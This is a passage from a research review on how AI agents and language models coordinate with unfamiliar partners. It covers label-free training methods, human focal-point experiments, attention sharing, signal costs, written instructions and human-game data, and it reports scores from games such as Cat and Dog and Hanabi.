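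| Game | Always safe | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round version | 50 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.53 | 7.10 |

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition discouraged a convention that nearly all the programs shared. The average score then fell below even the safe score, because some programs still used signals or failed to handle them.

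The definition can also prevent agents from forming a convention during play. In the ten-round game, Bob finds out after each round which lever was correct. He can stop for half a point in the first round, note which signal Alice used, and read her code from then on. This would earn $0.5 + 9 \times 10 = 90.5$ points, whichever code Alice started with. But an equivalent code could replace hers, so her code is arbitrary under the definition and the agents avoid it.

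When models played this game directly, the definition greatly reduced their scores. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 when paired with copies of themselves. With it, both revealed the lever every time and earned 50. In a harder version, Alice presses buttons without seeing which signals they produce, so she cannot choose the signals alphabetically. The models still averaged 82.01 and 76.95 there without the definition, but only about 50 with it. Hayler and colleagues count a game as a failure only if it earns 49.5 or less, so by their measure the definition made play more reliable in both versions, even though the agents lost much of their reward.

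A ban on arbitrary roles can also leave agents stuck. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's average improved from −149.69 to −15.86 because the bridge no longer collapsed. But its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player often waited for the other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find a better text automatically. The search started with five short definitions and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.4 proposed an edit to one of the best texts so far. Another step then revised Grok 4.1 Fast's programs to follow the new text, and the programs played each other in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The search kept a text unless another did at least as well in both games and better in one.

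The resulting definition is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. By this definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations, and avoid those that depend on the partner guessing one particular unstated reason. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's direct play more than the hand-written text did. It also gave modest gains when different models wrote the programs. When separate runs of one model wrote them, it helped only with the model and games used in the search. Neither definition improved play in a small version of Hanabi.

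Hayler and colleagues prefer missed opportunities to failures caused by arbitrary conventions. That seems right for a single Cat and Dog game, where a wrong guess loses 10 points. The preference is harder to justify over ten rounds, because one cautious round would be enough to learn the partner's code.

### Unreliable labels or poor reasoning

These failures could mean that labels are a bad basis for coordination, or that the models are bad at judging how a partner will read them. Two of the games help separate these explanations. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, signalling is better than the safe option if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, and programs by different models failed in only 3% of games. In Cat and Dog, signalling has to succeed more than 75% of the time, and the programs failed in 51% of games. An agent that could estimate these rates would signal in the first game and remove the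 barrier in the second, but most programs signalled in both.

This suggests that the main problem is poor judgement about partners. The Cat and Dog result supports this, since the definition led the models to switch to the safe option while the labels stayed the same. But the definition did not teach them to estimate how widely a convention is shared, or they would have kept the alphabetical code in Tiny Hanabi Fixed.

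Models can make the same mistake without relying on particular labels, as happened in the small Hanabi game. By convention, many human players give hints only about cards that the team will still need. Gemini 3 Pro once gave a hint that also pointed to a useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed its partner was following the convention, played the duplicate and lost the team's only life. As with the fifth-card code, permuting the colours would not have prevented this.

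Labels do cause some of the trouble. The rewards in the original Tiny Hanabi point to a single best code, and an agent that saw only the structure would not be distracted by an alphabetical one. Rewording Cat and Dog also changed what models did, even though the new wording added no information about the partner. Hayler and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot separate poor reasoning about a partner's beliefs from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

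A more direct test would be to tell models what percentage of other models use "on" for cat, and to vary that percentage. A model that reasons well about its partner should remove the barrier when the percentage is near 50% and use the light when it is near 100%.

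## Does coordinating with any partner require ignoring labels?

The case for label-free methods comes down to a short argument:

1. A rule for playing with strangers may use only what both players share.
2. Strangers do not share labels.
3. The rule must therefore ignore labels.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises depend on what it means to share something. Two players can see the same red lever without both noticing it, or both notice it without expecting each other to pull it.

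### What strangers share

In the game where all ten levers are worth 1 and one of them is red, a label-free agent matches its partner one time in ten, whoever that partner is.

Suppose an agent pulls the red lever without knowing whether its partner cares about colour. A share $s$ of partners pull red, a share $t$ pull the leftmost lever (which is not red), and the rest pull at random. The agent earns

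$$s + \frac{1-s-t}{10},$$

which is more than 0.1 whenever $9s$ is greater than $t$. Pulling red is worse than ignoring the labels only if partners who pull the leftmost lever outnumber those who pull red by more than nine to one. In this game, then, a rule can do well with a label that many partners don't use. An agent pays a real price for using labels only when ignoring them would have given it something better than a random choice.

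Agents that have never met may share some labels but not others. The argument for ignoring labels holds for a name like "lever 4", because two programs may store the levers in different orders.

Other players see the same labels but rank them differently. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 10. DeepSeek V3.2 listed the pairs that pay the maximum of 1 as (0,0), (1,0) and every pair of equal numbers from 2 to 10. It chose 6 because it is the midpoint of 2 to 10 and people like to "meet in the middle". A partner who prefers the lowest or highest number in that range would not match it.

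DeepSeek also overlooked an option that needs no labels. According to its own list, if the second player picks 0, the first player earns the maximum with either 0 or 1. No other number gives a partner two good replies, so 0 stands out for the second player because of the payoff structure. DeepSeek rejected 0, saying that it earns nothing unless both players choose it, which contradicts the list.

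If both players see a label and rank it the same way, the premise that strangers do not share labels is false, and the argument gives no reason to ignore the label. But an agent still has to work out whether its partner ranks the label the same way.

### One red lever among the 1-point levers

Now return to the original game, with nine 1-point levers and one lever worth 0.9, and paint one of the 1-point levers red. Let a share $s$ of partners always pull red, while the rest ignore labels and pull the 0.9 lever. Pulling red earns $s$ on average, and ignoring labels earns $0.9(1-s)$. Red is better when

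$$s > \frac{0.9}{1.9} \approx 0.47.$$

The rewards for each pairing are simple:

| | Partner pulls red | Partner ignores labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent pulls red | 1 | 0 |
| Agent ignores labels | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that uses the colour and an agent that ignores it earn nothing together, although each does well with a partner that treats the colour the same way. Ignoring labels therefore has the main drawback of a convention, since it works only if the partner does it too.

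The threshold rises with the value of the structural alternative, the odd lever. If that lever is worth $x$, red is better when $s$ exceeds $x/(1+x)$. The threshold is about 33% for a lever worth 0.5 and about 11% for one worth 0.12, which other-play would still choose.

Partners from self-play shift the balance further towards red. Suppose 40% of partners come from self-play and are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers, while 30% pull red and 30% pull the 0.9 lever. Pulling red then earns an average of $0.3 + 0.4/9 \approx 0.34$ points, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.27.

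An agent could hedge by pulling the red lever 47% of the time and the 0.9 lever otherwise. It would average about 0.47 both with partners who use the colour and with partners who ignore labels. But it would still earn nothing with a partner who always pulls the seventh lever, if that lever isn't red.

To guarantee a positive average reward with any partner, an agent has to pull every lever some of the time. The best guarantee comes from pulling each 1-point lever with probability 0.0989 and the 0.9 lever with probability 0.1099, which earns about 0.099 on average whatever the partner does. If the agent favoured the red lever, it would have to pull some other lever less often, and it would earn less with a partner who always pulls that other lever. The best guarantee therefore does require ignoring labels, but it is only about a tenth of the available reward.

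Other-play does not offer this guarantee, because Hu and colleagues designed it for partners whose designers also use it and share no labels. For a wider group of partners, the better choice depends on $s$, which an agent can only estimate from evidence about its partners. With people, $s$ might well be above 0.47, since almost nobody in Faillo and co-workers' experiment chose a unique option that paid slightly less than the others.

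### How sure the players have to be

Even if both players would like to pull red, each may doubt that the other will. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) illustrates the problem with two friends, Agnes and Bertram, climbing a mountain by different routes. They want to spend the night at the top, but have agreed to go down to a hut if the weather turns bad. Each carries half the equipment they need at the top, so they must end up in the same place.

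Agnes and Bertram both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Bertram texts Agnes to suggest meeting at the hut and asks her to confirm, because the network is unreliable. She does, but she can't tell whether her confirmation arrived. If he confirms that he got it, he can't tell whether that message arrived, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee that they meet at the hut. Suppose $n$ were the smallest number that was enough. Whoever sends message $n$ doesn't know whether it arrived. For all the sender knows, only $n-1$ messages got through, which is not enough, so the sender can't safely go to the hut. This contradicts the assumption that $n$ messages were enough. A guarantee requires common knowledge of the storm, and Lewis also required common knowledge for a convention. In a version of this problem analysed by the economist Ariel Rubinstein,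 both players should in theory carry on as if there were no storm, however many messages arrive.

Players don't need a guarantee that their partner will pull the red lever, and merely knowing that the other can see it wouldn't give them one. An agent that wants the highest average reward should pull red once the chance that its partner does so exceeds 0.47. It can estimate that chance from a record of what similar partners have done, without working out what they believe about its beliefs.

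The chain of beliefs matters again if the partners choose by the same kind of estimate. If they all expect $s$ to be above 0.47, they all pull red, and if they all expect it to be lower, they all pull the 0.9 lever. Either way, their expectation turns out to be right. The reward is a tenth of a point higher when they all pull red, but a player can't tell from the rewards which expectation the others hold.

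People often try to coordinate with much less than common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues tested this with 802 participants in a game about two coworkers who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. The coworkers do best if both go to the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If they go to different places, both lose far more than if both had gone to the office.

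Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that the colleague came at either 8:40 or 9:00. A colleague who came at 9:00 will be in the office, so going there looks safer. But if people who arrive at 8:50 go to the office, someone who arrives at 8:40 has the same worry about a colleague who came at 8:50, and so on back to the earliest arrivals. Participants still tried to meet in the canteen, even when they shared very little knowledge and despite repeated penalties. They seem to have treated a few layers of shared knowledge as common knowledge. Players like these would probably try the red lever, but that doesn't show that they would succeed.

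### Seeing the colours but missing the pattern

Players can see a label and still find it hard to use. In *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, Blume and Gneezy (2010) gave students at the Technion in Israel a disk with five equal sectors, three white and two black. Two players each chose a sector, and each earned 20 shekels (about $5 at the time) if they chose the same one. The colours did not affect the payoffs. Between the two choices, the experimenters rotated the disk at random and flipped it half the time, so players could not coordinate using rules such as "the top one" or "the next one clockwise".

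In one version, a single white sector lay between the two black ones, so two players who both looked for it were certain to match. Two players who both chose a black sector matched only half the time. But the black sectors were easier to notice, because a player only had to see that there were fewer of them.

Blume and Gneezy tested whether people missed the unique sector or saw it but did not trust a partner to see it. They had some students play against themselves, choosing a sector twice with the disk turned in between. Of 30 students who began this way, 17 first chose the unique sector, compared with 11 of 30 who began with a partner. This difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$), but it becomes much clearer after adding another session in which 80 players had partners and only 18 chose the unique sector.

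Blume and Gneezy explain the difference with variable frame theory, developed by the economist Michael Bacharach, in which players can choose only among options they can describe to themselves. Players who notice only black and white choose a black sector. A player who also notices the unique sector chooses it only if enough partners are likely to have noticed it too. If a share $h$ of players chooses the unique sector and everyone else chooses black, the unique sector is the better choice when $h$ exceeds $(1-h)/2$, which is when $h$ is more than a third.

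Blume and Gneezy's counts let us work out which choice would have been better in each group. The table gives the chance of matching a randomly chosen member of the group. In the version with adjacent black sectors, the unique sector is the white one opposite them, which people found harder to spot.

| Players paired with a partner | Unique sector | A black sector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black sectors apart, no earlier play against self | 23% | 35% |
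| Black sectors adjacent, no earlier play against self | 13% | 30% |
| Black sectors adjacent, after playing against self | 33% | 22% |
| Black sectors apart, after playing against self | 80% | at most 10% |

Students who noticed the unique sector but ignored it were right in the first two groups and would have been wrong in the others. The students never learned the results of earlier choices, so playing against themselves apparently helped them notice the unique sector by making them think through both players' choices. The game, its labels and its payoffs stayed the same, but the best way to use the labels depended on what partners had recently done.

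A player can also signal that they have noticed the unique sector. In other sessions, some players could turn down the disk game for an alternative that paid at least as much on average as two players would earn by both choosing black. Passing up the alternative makes sense only if a player has noticed the unique sector and expects their partner to infer this. Blume and Gneezy found that players did signal in this way, and that their partners then chose the unique sector more often.

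### Five cards and nothing to choose by

Ignoring labels is enough to coordinate in the lever game with a 0.9 lever, because the game's structure makes one option stand out. Benintendi and colleagues designed the Card Alignment Game to show what happens when no option stands out. Two players see five cards in different colours. For seven steps each player points to a card, and then each privately picks one. They earn 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise.

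Ordinary self-play agents learned to match perfectly by agreeing on a rule like "always pick green", but did no better than chance with partners from other runs (cross-play). Agents trained with other-play, which scrambled the colours and positions separately for each agent, matched about one time in five even with their training partners, which is no better than chance. Agents trained with a large entropy bonus also failed to beat chance in cross-play at any setting Benintendi and colleagues tried.

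Other-play failed here because the agents had no way to coordinate their choices without labels, not because they were poorly trained. The agents point for seven steps, but neither sees where the other points. Each observes only its own arrangement of the cards and whether it is time to choose. Without labels, then, no method can do better than one in five.

Benintendi and colleagues connected the agents through a method called MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), which imitates the way people look at what they intend to pick up and follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra part of its own image. During training, the program translates this map into the receiver's arrangement of the cards, so that the partner's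 attention to a card appears on the same card even if the two agents see it in different places and colours.

MATE keeps other-play's scrambling and adds a term to the training objective. The program adds up agent $i$'s attention over the area of each object $e$ to get $p_t^i(e)$, the share of its attention that the object receives at step $t$. It also computes a target, $q_t^j(e)$, from the objects that the partner $j$ will attend to from that step on, with more weight on those it attends to sooner. The added loss over $T$ steps is

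$$-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q_t^j(e)\log p_t^i(e).$$

The loss is small if each agent looks at what its partner will soon look at. Both agents learn to anticipate each other, so their attention tends to settle on the same card, which they then pick.

Over 48 training runs, MATE agents averaged 0.872 with their own partners and 0.823 with partners from other runs. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Benintendi and colleagues removed them one at a time:

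- Without other-play's scrambling, the agents matched perfectly in self-play but fell to chance in cross-play, because they went back to private conventions.
- Without the partner's attention map, they did no better than other-play.
- Without the added loss, they stayed at chance, even though they could still see each other's attention.

Benintendi and colleagues conclude from the last result that attention means nothing to a stranger unless training ties it to objects. That may be true of what their agents could learn, but in principle a label-free pair could coordinate without the added loss. Suppose each agent looks at one card at random and sees which card the other is looking at. If they are looking at the same card, both stay with it. If not, each tosses a coin to choose between the two cards. They fail only if their first looks differ and all of the next seven choices, including the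 final pick, differ too. The probability of that is

$$\frac{4}{5}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.006.$$

The pair would match more than 99% of the time. The added loss may therefore help agents learn a strategy they would otherwise have trouble finding, because the game rewards them only once, at the end.

MATE also did better than ordinary self-play in a game in which two agents have 50 steps to collect apples on a grid and can only pick them up together. It scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for self-play. Several apples are usually equally good, and agents that approach different ones waste time. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen with the hidden recipe, MATE's cross-play score was 132.2 and other-play's was 116.8. The standard errors are 3.0 and 10.9, so the difference could be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which gave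 them few opportunities to use each other's attention.

The partners in these tests were all trained with the same method. An agent without an attention map, or one that looks at cards it doesn't mean to pick, would not give a MATE agent the signal it needs. MATE also requires a program that identifies the relevant objects during training. Benintendi and colleagues did not test it with people. MATE agents don't need shared colour names, but they still need a shared way of showing and reading attention.

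### What past choices can add

Players who see each other's choices can use them to distinguish options that were initially equivalent. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) analysed repeated coordination games in which players have identical preferences but are unsure how a partner will choose among equally good options. In some of their examples, players use precedents as focal points.

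With three identical levers and interchangeable players, one round is enough for the players to coordinate in every later round. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, quote Haller and Crawford's rule for this case. After a match, both players repeat their choice, because the other two levers are still indistinguishable and they could not reliably switch to the same one. After a mismatch, both move to the lever that neither has pulled. Other-play learned this strategy in the three-lever game where off-belief learning failed.

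The rule works because there are exactly three levers. With $n$ levers, after a mismatch, each player can toss a coin between the two levers already pulled and match half the time. If both instead choose at random among the levers nobody has pulled, they match with probability $1/(n-2)$.

| Levers | Choose between the two pulled levers | Choose among the unpulled levers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
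| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |

With four levers, going back to the two pulled levers and choosing between the two unpulled ones work equally well, but players who choose different methods are certain to miss each other. With five, patient players may prefer the three unpulled levers. Their chance of matching is lower at first, but a second miss would leave only one unpulled lever, so they could be certain of matching in the next round. With six or more, going back to the pulled levers is better. Once the players match on one of these, however, they can also identify the other, so they can either stay where they are or alternate between the two, which creates the same kind of tie as in the two-stage lever game.

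Extra information can bring the tie back even with three levers. Suppose both players know which of them is Player 1. After Player 1 pulls A and Player 2 pulls B, they can still both move to the third lever, C. But now they can also agree that Player 2 always joins Player 1 at A, or that Player 1 always joins Player 2 at B. Each of the three rules guarantees a match if both players follow it. If two designers choose among these rules independently and at random, their agents recover from a mismatch only one time in three and average

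$$\frac{1}{3} + \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{8}{9}$$

over the two rounds, compared with 4/3 for interchangeable players. The designers would do better to ignore who is Player 1, even though both of them know it. They could agree to prefer rules that would still work if the players were interchangeable, but this is a principle for breaking ties, and the game's structure doesn't require it.

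Goyal and Janssen argue that precedent always depends on some earlier convention, because countless patterns fit any record of past matches. They adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show that even "do the same again" can be ambiguous. Suppose one player has a word that means the top option through today and the bottom option from tomorrow on. If both players repeat what they each call the same action, they will choose different options tomorrow, and each can say the other switched.

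Nobody speaks such a language, and Goyal and Janssen acknowledge that people generally coordinate well. They argue that people do so by relying on a background they already share, which they need even when they can learn from a partner's behaviour. If a player is sure that the partner will eventually switch, and each round thinks the switch is more likely than not to come now, the player will keep anticipating it and never match a partner who always does the same thing. To learn that the partner is consistent, the player must have considered it possible from the start.

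People don't always find the best way to use the history of play. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports that people learned optimally when the game was simple and gave them little information, but that more complexity or irrelevant information could prevent this, even in games with a single best strategy.

Players who expect to meet many times may have reason to give up some reward early on. Haller and Crawford describe players who sometimes begin with options that would otherwise be inferior, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. The ten-lever game offers a similar opportunity if the players see each other's choices. Two label-free agents that always pull the 0.9 lever score 0.1 less per round than they would by matching on a 1-point lever. They could instead pull 1-point levers at random, each toss a coin to choose between the two pulled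 levers after a mismatch, and repeat their first match from then on, which gives them a convention they formed themselves. They miss about 1.8 rounds on average this way, so in games of 18 or more rounds they can expect to score more than by always pulling the 0.9 lever.

The history of play can help an agent that uses the red lever work with one that ignores labels. After their first mismatch, the red lever is the only 1-point lever that either has pulled, so the label-free agent can identify it without using its colour. If the label-free agent then joins its partner there, both can earn 1 in every later round. But if each agent copies the other's last choice, they will swap levers and miss again. The rule "take the better of the two levers already pulled" avoids this. However, an agent trained only with others that always pull the 0.9 lever has no practice with such a mismatch. Hayler and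 colleagues' written definition also discouraged language models from forming this kind of convention during play.

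## Keeping only the differences that people notice

An agent that ignores labels passes up the red lever even when its partner is sure to pull it, but one that uses every label may act on differences that no partner would notice, such as the order in which its program stores the levers. Researchers have tried several ways to train agents between these extremes. The methods differ in which differences an agent may use and in how its choices come to match what people notice.

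| Approach | Differences the agent can use | Source of its fit with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Resemblance between an action and what the agent sees | The network's design, and the researchers' choice among its results |
| Costs and frequencies | The effort a signal takes and how common a meaning is | The task itself |
| Written instruction | Whatever the instruction mentions | The people who write and read it |
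| Human games | Habits that recur in recorded games | The players in the recordings |
| Relabelled partners | Conventions that a partner reveals during play | No knowledge of people in advance |

### Matching cards that look alike

A customer wants strawberries from a shop that also sells blueberries, but shares no language with the clerk. Waving a red hat would probably work, although nobody has agreed that a red hat means strawberries. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to describe an ability that ordinary self-play agents lack, since they are as likely to wave the red hat for blueberries as for strawberries.

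Their test is a game called Hint-Guess. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, and both can see all ten. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The program picks one of the guesser's cards as the target and reveals it only to the hinter. The hinter shows a card from their own hand, and the guesser picks a card from the guesser's hand. The pair earns 1 if the pick has the same number and letter as the target, and 0 otherwise. The program shuffles the cards so that players cannot use position as a code.

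If the hinter has a copy of the target, most people would show it. If not, they would look for a card with the same number or letter. Sometimes the hinter has neither. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. The hinter should show 3C, which has nothing in common with 2A. The guesser can reason that a hinter who meant 1B would have shown 1B, so 3C must stand for the other card. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. The players don't need to agree on it separately, because it follows once both expect similar cards to go together.

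An ordinary network takes the cards as input and has a separate output for each action. Nothing in its design connects the action "show 2B" with the target 2B. Ma and colleagues compared such networks with several that use attention, a mechanism that compares items in pairs by multiplying their features. In the version that worked, the network receives each possible action as another card, alongside the cards it observes, and estimates that action's value. Even before the network applies its learned weights, the product is 2 for identical cards, 1 for cards that share only a number or a letter, and 0 for the rest.

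They trained 20 pairs of agents with each method. The table gives the average scores, where random play earns about 0.28.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Recurrent network | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Attention to observations only | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Attention to observations and actions | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| The same, only runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
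| The same, only runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Other-play, feedforward network | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1, feedforward network | 0.29 | 0.27 |

With attention to actions, some runs settled on similarity and others learned the reverse, in which the hinter shows a card as unlike the target as possible. Agents cooperated well with partners from their own group but scored close to zero with partners from the other, which is why the overall cross-play score is only 0.37. The network's design makes resemblance easy to use, but the random start of training seems to decide whether resemblance means "this one" or "not this one". Ma and colleagues then chose the similarity group for their test with people.

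In this version of the game, designers could have made that choice without knowing anything about people. Of the nine kinds of card, one matches 2B exactly and four share nothing with it, so dissimilarity is a less precise signal and earns less in self-play. Designers who each kept their best run would probably all keep one that matches similar cards. With three cards per player, the two groups score almost the same, 0.81 and 0.80, so keeping the best run is no longer a reliable way to choose between them.

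Strictly, resemblance isn't part of the game's structure either. The hinter's cards don't affect the reward, so renaming the features in the hinter's hand alone is a symmetry. If other-play used all such renamings, matching similar cards would be useless. Ma and colleagues applied the same renaming to both hands, which preserves the resemblance, so other-play's low score probably reflects a failure to learn. In a simpler version where both players hold the same three cards, other-play agents learned to use resemblance and scored 0.90 in cross-play. Off-belief learning has a more basic problem, because hints in this game, like the light in Cat and Dog, carry no reward penalty and have no literal meaning.

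In the human test, ten university students each gave hints in 15 games and then guessed from another student's hints. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn a partner's habits. The researchers also gave all 150 hints to their agents. The students guessed the target 75% of the time and the similarity agents 77%, a difference of about three games. The similarity agents chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the feedforward agents, which barely did better than chance. These results are good evidence that the similarity agents interpreted these students' hints about as well as other students did. The test doesn't show whether people would understand the agents' hints, because the agents only guessed.

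In a second version of Hint-Guess, each player has three cards, and each card shows only a number from 0 to 19. When Ma and colleagues encoded the numbers so that nearby ones looked similar to the network, the agents learned to match the two hands in order. If the hinter has 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser has 2, 3 and 4, the hinter shows 1 to mean 2, 2 to mean 3 and 3 to mean 4. In another group of runs, the agents again learned the reverse, and both groups scored at least 0.92 in cross-play. Matching in order lets the hinter indicate any of the guesser's three cards, but a person who wanted the guesser to choose 2 might show a 2, which the agent would take to mean 3. Ma and colleagues didn't test this version with people.

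### Cheap signals for common meanings

Two parties might also both notice differences in effort. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, describe a robot that signals to a camera by moving to a place on a grid. Farther places take more energy to reach, and some messages are more common than others. If the robot and the camera both learn this, they can use the lowest-energy signal for the most common message, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on.

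A small example shows why this code stands out. Three meanings occur with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which follow the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3. Three signals cost 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. There are six ways to pair the signals with the meanings, and all of them communicate perfectly. The recommended pairing has an average cost of

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3}{11} = \frac{18}{11} \approx 1.64.$$

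The next best pairing has an average cost of 19/11 (about 1.73), and the reverse order has an average cost of 26/11 (about 2.36). If the meanings were equally common, every pairing would have an average cost of 2. The pairings would also tie if every signal had the same cost, so singling out one code requires differences in both how common the meanings are and how much the signals cost.

If a second 2-unit signal is added, a self-play pair can save energy by using one 2-unit signal for the second meaning and the other for the third, which brings its average energy use to 16/11 units. But nothing determines which signal gets which meaning, so separately trained pairs agree only half the time, and strangers understand each other in about 77% of cases. A label-free pair treats the two signals as the same, uses either of them for the second meaning, and keeps the 3-unit signal for the third.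 It uses 2/11 of a unit more energy on average than the self-play pair, but is understood every time.

Bullard and colleagues tested this with five meanings and 17 signals. One signal took the least energy to send, and the other 16 fell into four groups, with every signal in a group taking the same energy. Self-play agents gave the right meaning a probability of 0.95 with their own partners and 0.24 with strangers. Other-play agents that had the correct list of interchangeable signals gave it a probability of 0.93 with both.

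Their own method reached the same score without the list. It trains several pairs by self-play, then looks for relabellings that turn one pair's policy into another's. It adds these to a list of symmetries, trains new pairs with other-play, and repeats until agents do as well with strangers as with their own partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* later used a related idea in Hanabi.

When the researchers made the meanings equally common, the score with strangers fell to 0.20, which is chance. When they instead removed the penalty for signalling, the score was 0.27, below the 0.44 that agents would have scored by always guessing the most common meaning.

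Poor training lowers scores with strangers more than it lowers scores in self-play. In an easier task, ten signals all had different costs, so there was a single best code. Agents trained through self-play still scored only 0.42 with strangers, because many runs had settled on a code with a slightly higher cost. When the researchers kept only the best tenth of the runs, the score rose to 0.96.

An earlier study by the same group, *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), used agents that signal by moving their joints in a simulated 3D world. These agents could also learn codes that worked with new partners, but this was hard in practice. To help, the researchers gave them a planned sequence of training tasks and showed them the feature they could use to coordinate.

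Neither method uses any information about what people find salient. The agents assume that the effort each signal takes and the frequency of each meaning are the same for both of them. In the three-meaning example, a sender and a receiver who disagreed about which of the two rarer meanings was more common would swap them and understand each other only 55% of the time. Effort can also differ, since a gesture that is easy for a person may be hard for a robot arm.

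### Steering training with a written instruction

A person could also tell an agent what kind of partner to be. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) use a language model to turn a written instruction into a preference among actions, which guides ordinary training.

They demonstrate it with a game called Say-Select. Five balls are each worth 1 or −1, and only Alice can see the values. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up scores its value, then goes back on the table worth −1. The obvious code is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. But any other consistent code earns just as much, and different self-play runs learn different codes.

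Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction to select the same number as his partner. A small language model then estimated how likely each of Bob's actions was, given the instruction and Alice's latest number. During training, Bob chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p(a \mid \tau),$$

where $Q$ is the usual estimate of future reward, $p$ is the language model's probability and $\lambda$ sets its influence. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.25$, an action with a probability of 0.8 gets a lead of 0.69 over an equally rewarding one with a probability of 0.05. That is enough to break a tie, though it could also favour a somewhat worse action.

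In all ten training runs, the agents learned the obvious code. The instruction didn't cover when Bob should stop, and the language model was too weak to work it out, so Bob learned from the rewards that a repeated number meant no good balls were left.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions. One told the agent to treat a colour hint as a reason to play a card, as many experienced players do, and the other told it to treat a rank hint that way. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to judge which actions fitted each instruction. The resulting agents used the kind of hint they had been told to use, and scored within a few tenths of a point of ordinary agents in both self-play and cross-play.

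Ten people then each played one game with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

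The samples are small, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, but the last result is clearly better than the others. The benefit came from letting people read the instruction. When they couldn't, an agent following a strategy that humans could describe was no easier to play with than the ordinary one. The experiment supports telling a partner what to expect, but gives no evidence that a language model can work out what people would do unprompted. It is also not zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, because reading the instruction amounts to agreeing on a strategy beforehand.

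The agents also needed the instruction during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to an agent that had already been trained, that agent played worse with copies of itself and hardly better with agents that had trained on the same instruction.

### Learning from people's games

Recorded games can show which differences matter to a particular group of players. An agent that only imitates the recordings tends to play badly, because one unusual move can lead to a position that the recordings don't cover. Researchers therefore combine imitation with training for reward. One approach, a best response to imitation, trains a second agent to score well with the imitating agent as its fixed partner.

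*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested an agent of this kind with people, along with piKL3, which also searches ahead during play while staying close to human-like moves. For comparison, human experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi played with the same range of partners. Random usernames hid which players were bots, and the bots waited before moving so that their speed would not reveal them.

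Both bots scored higher than the experts overall. The bots tended to do better with non-expert partners, but experts had a clear lead when paired with other experts. This split is uncertain because there were few games in each group. According to the study, many advanced players rarely play the ordinary two-player game and mostly play with people they know. Playing with strangers is a different skill, and the experts may have had little practice at it.

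In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues set up a challenge that allows a fairer comparison between label-free methods and methods that use human games. They released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for training and kept the rest of their collection private. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games against hidden human-like partners.

In the self-play that refined these partners, the new policy $\pi$ minimised a loss with a penalty for straying from the imitation of human games, $\pi_{BC}$:

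$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{BC} \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss for self-play, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the imitation policy. When two conventions earn the same reward, the second term favours the one used in the human games.

The table gives the average scores published with the challenge.

| Method | Human games | Two players | Three players |
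|---|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to imitation | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play kept close to imitation | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
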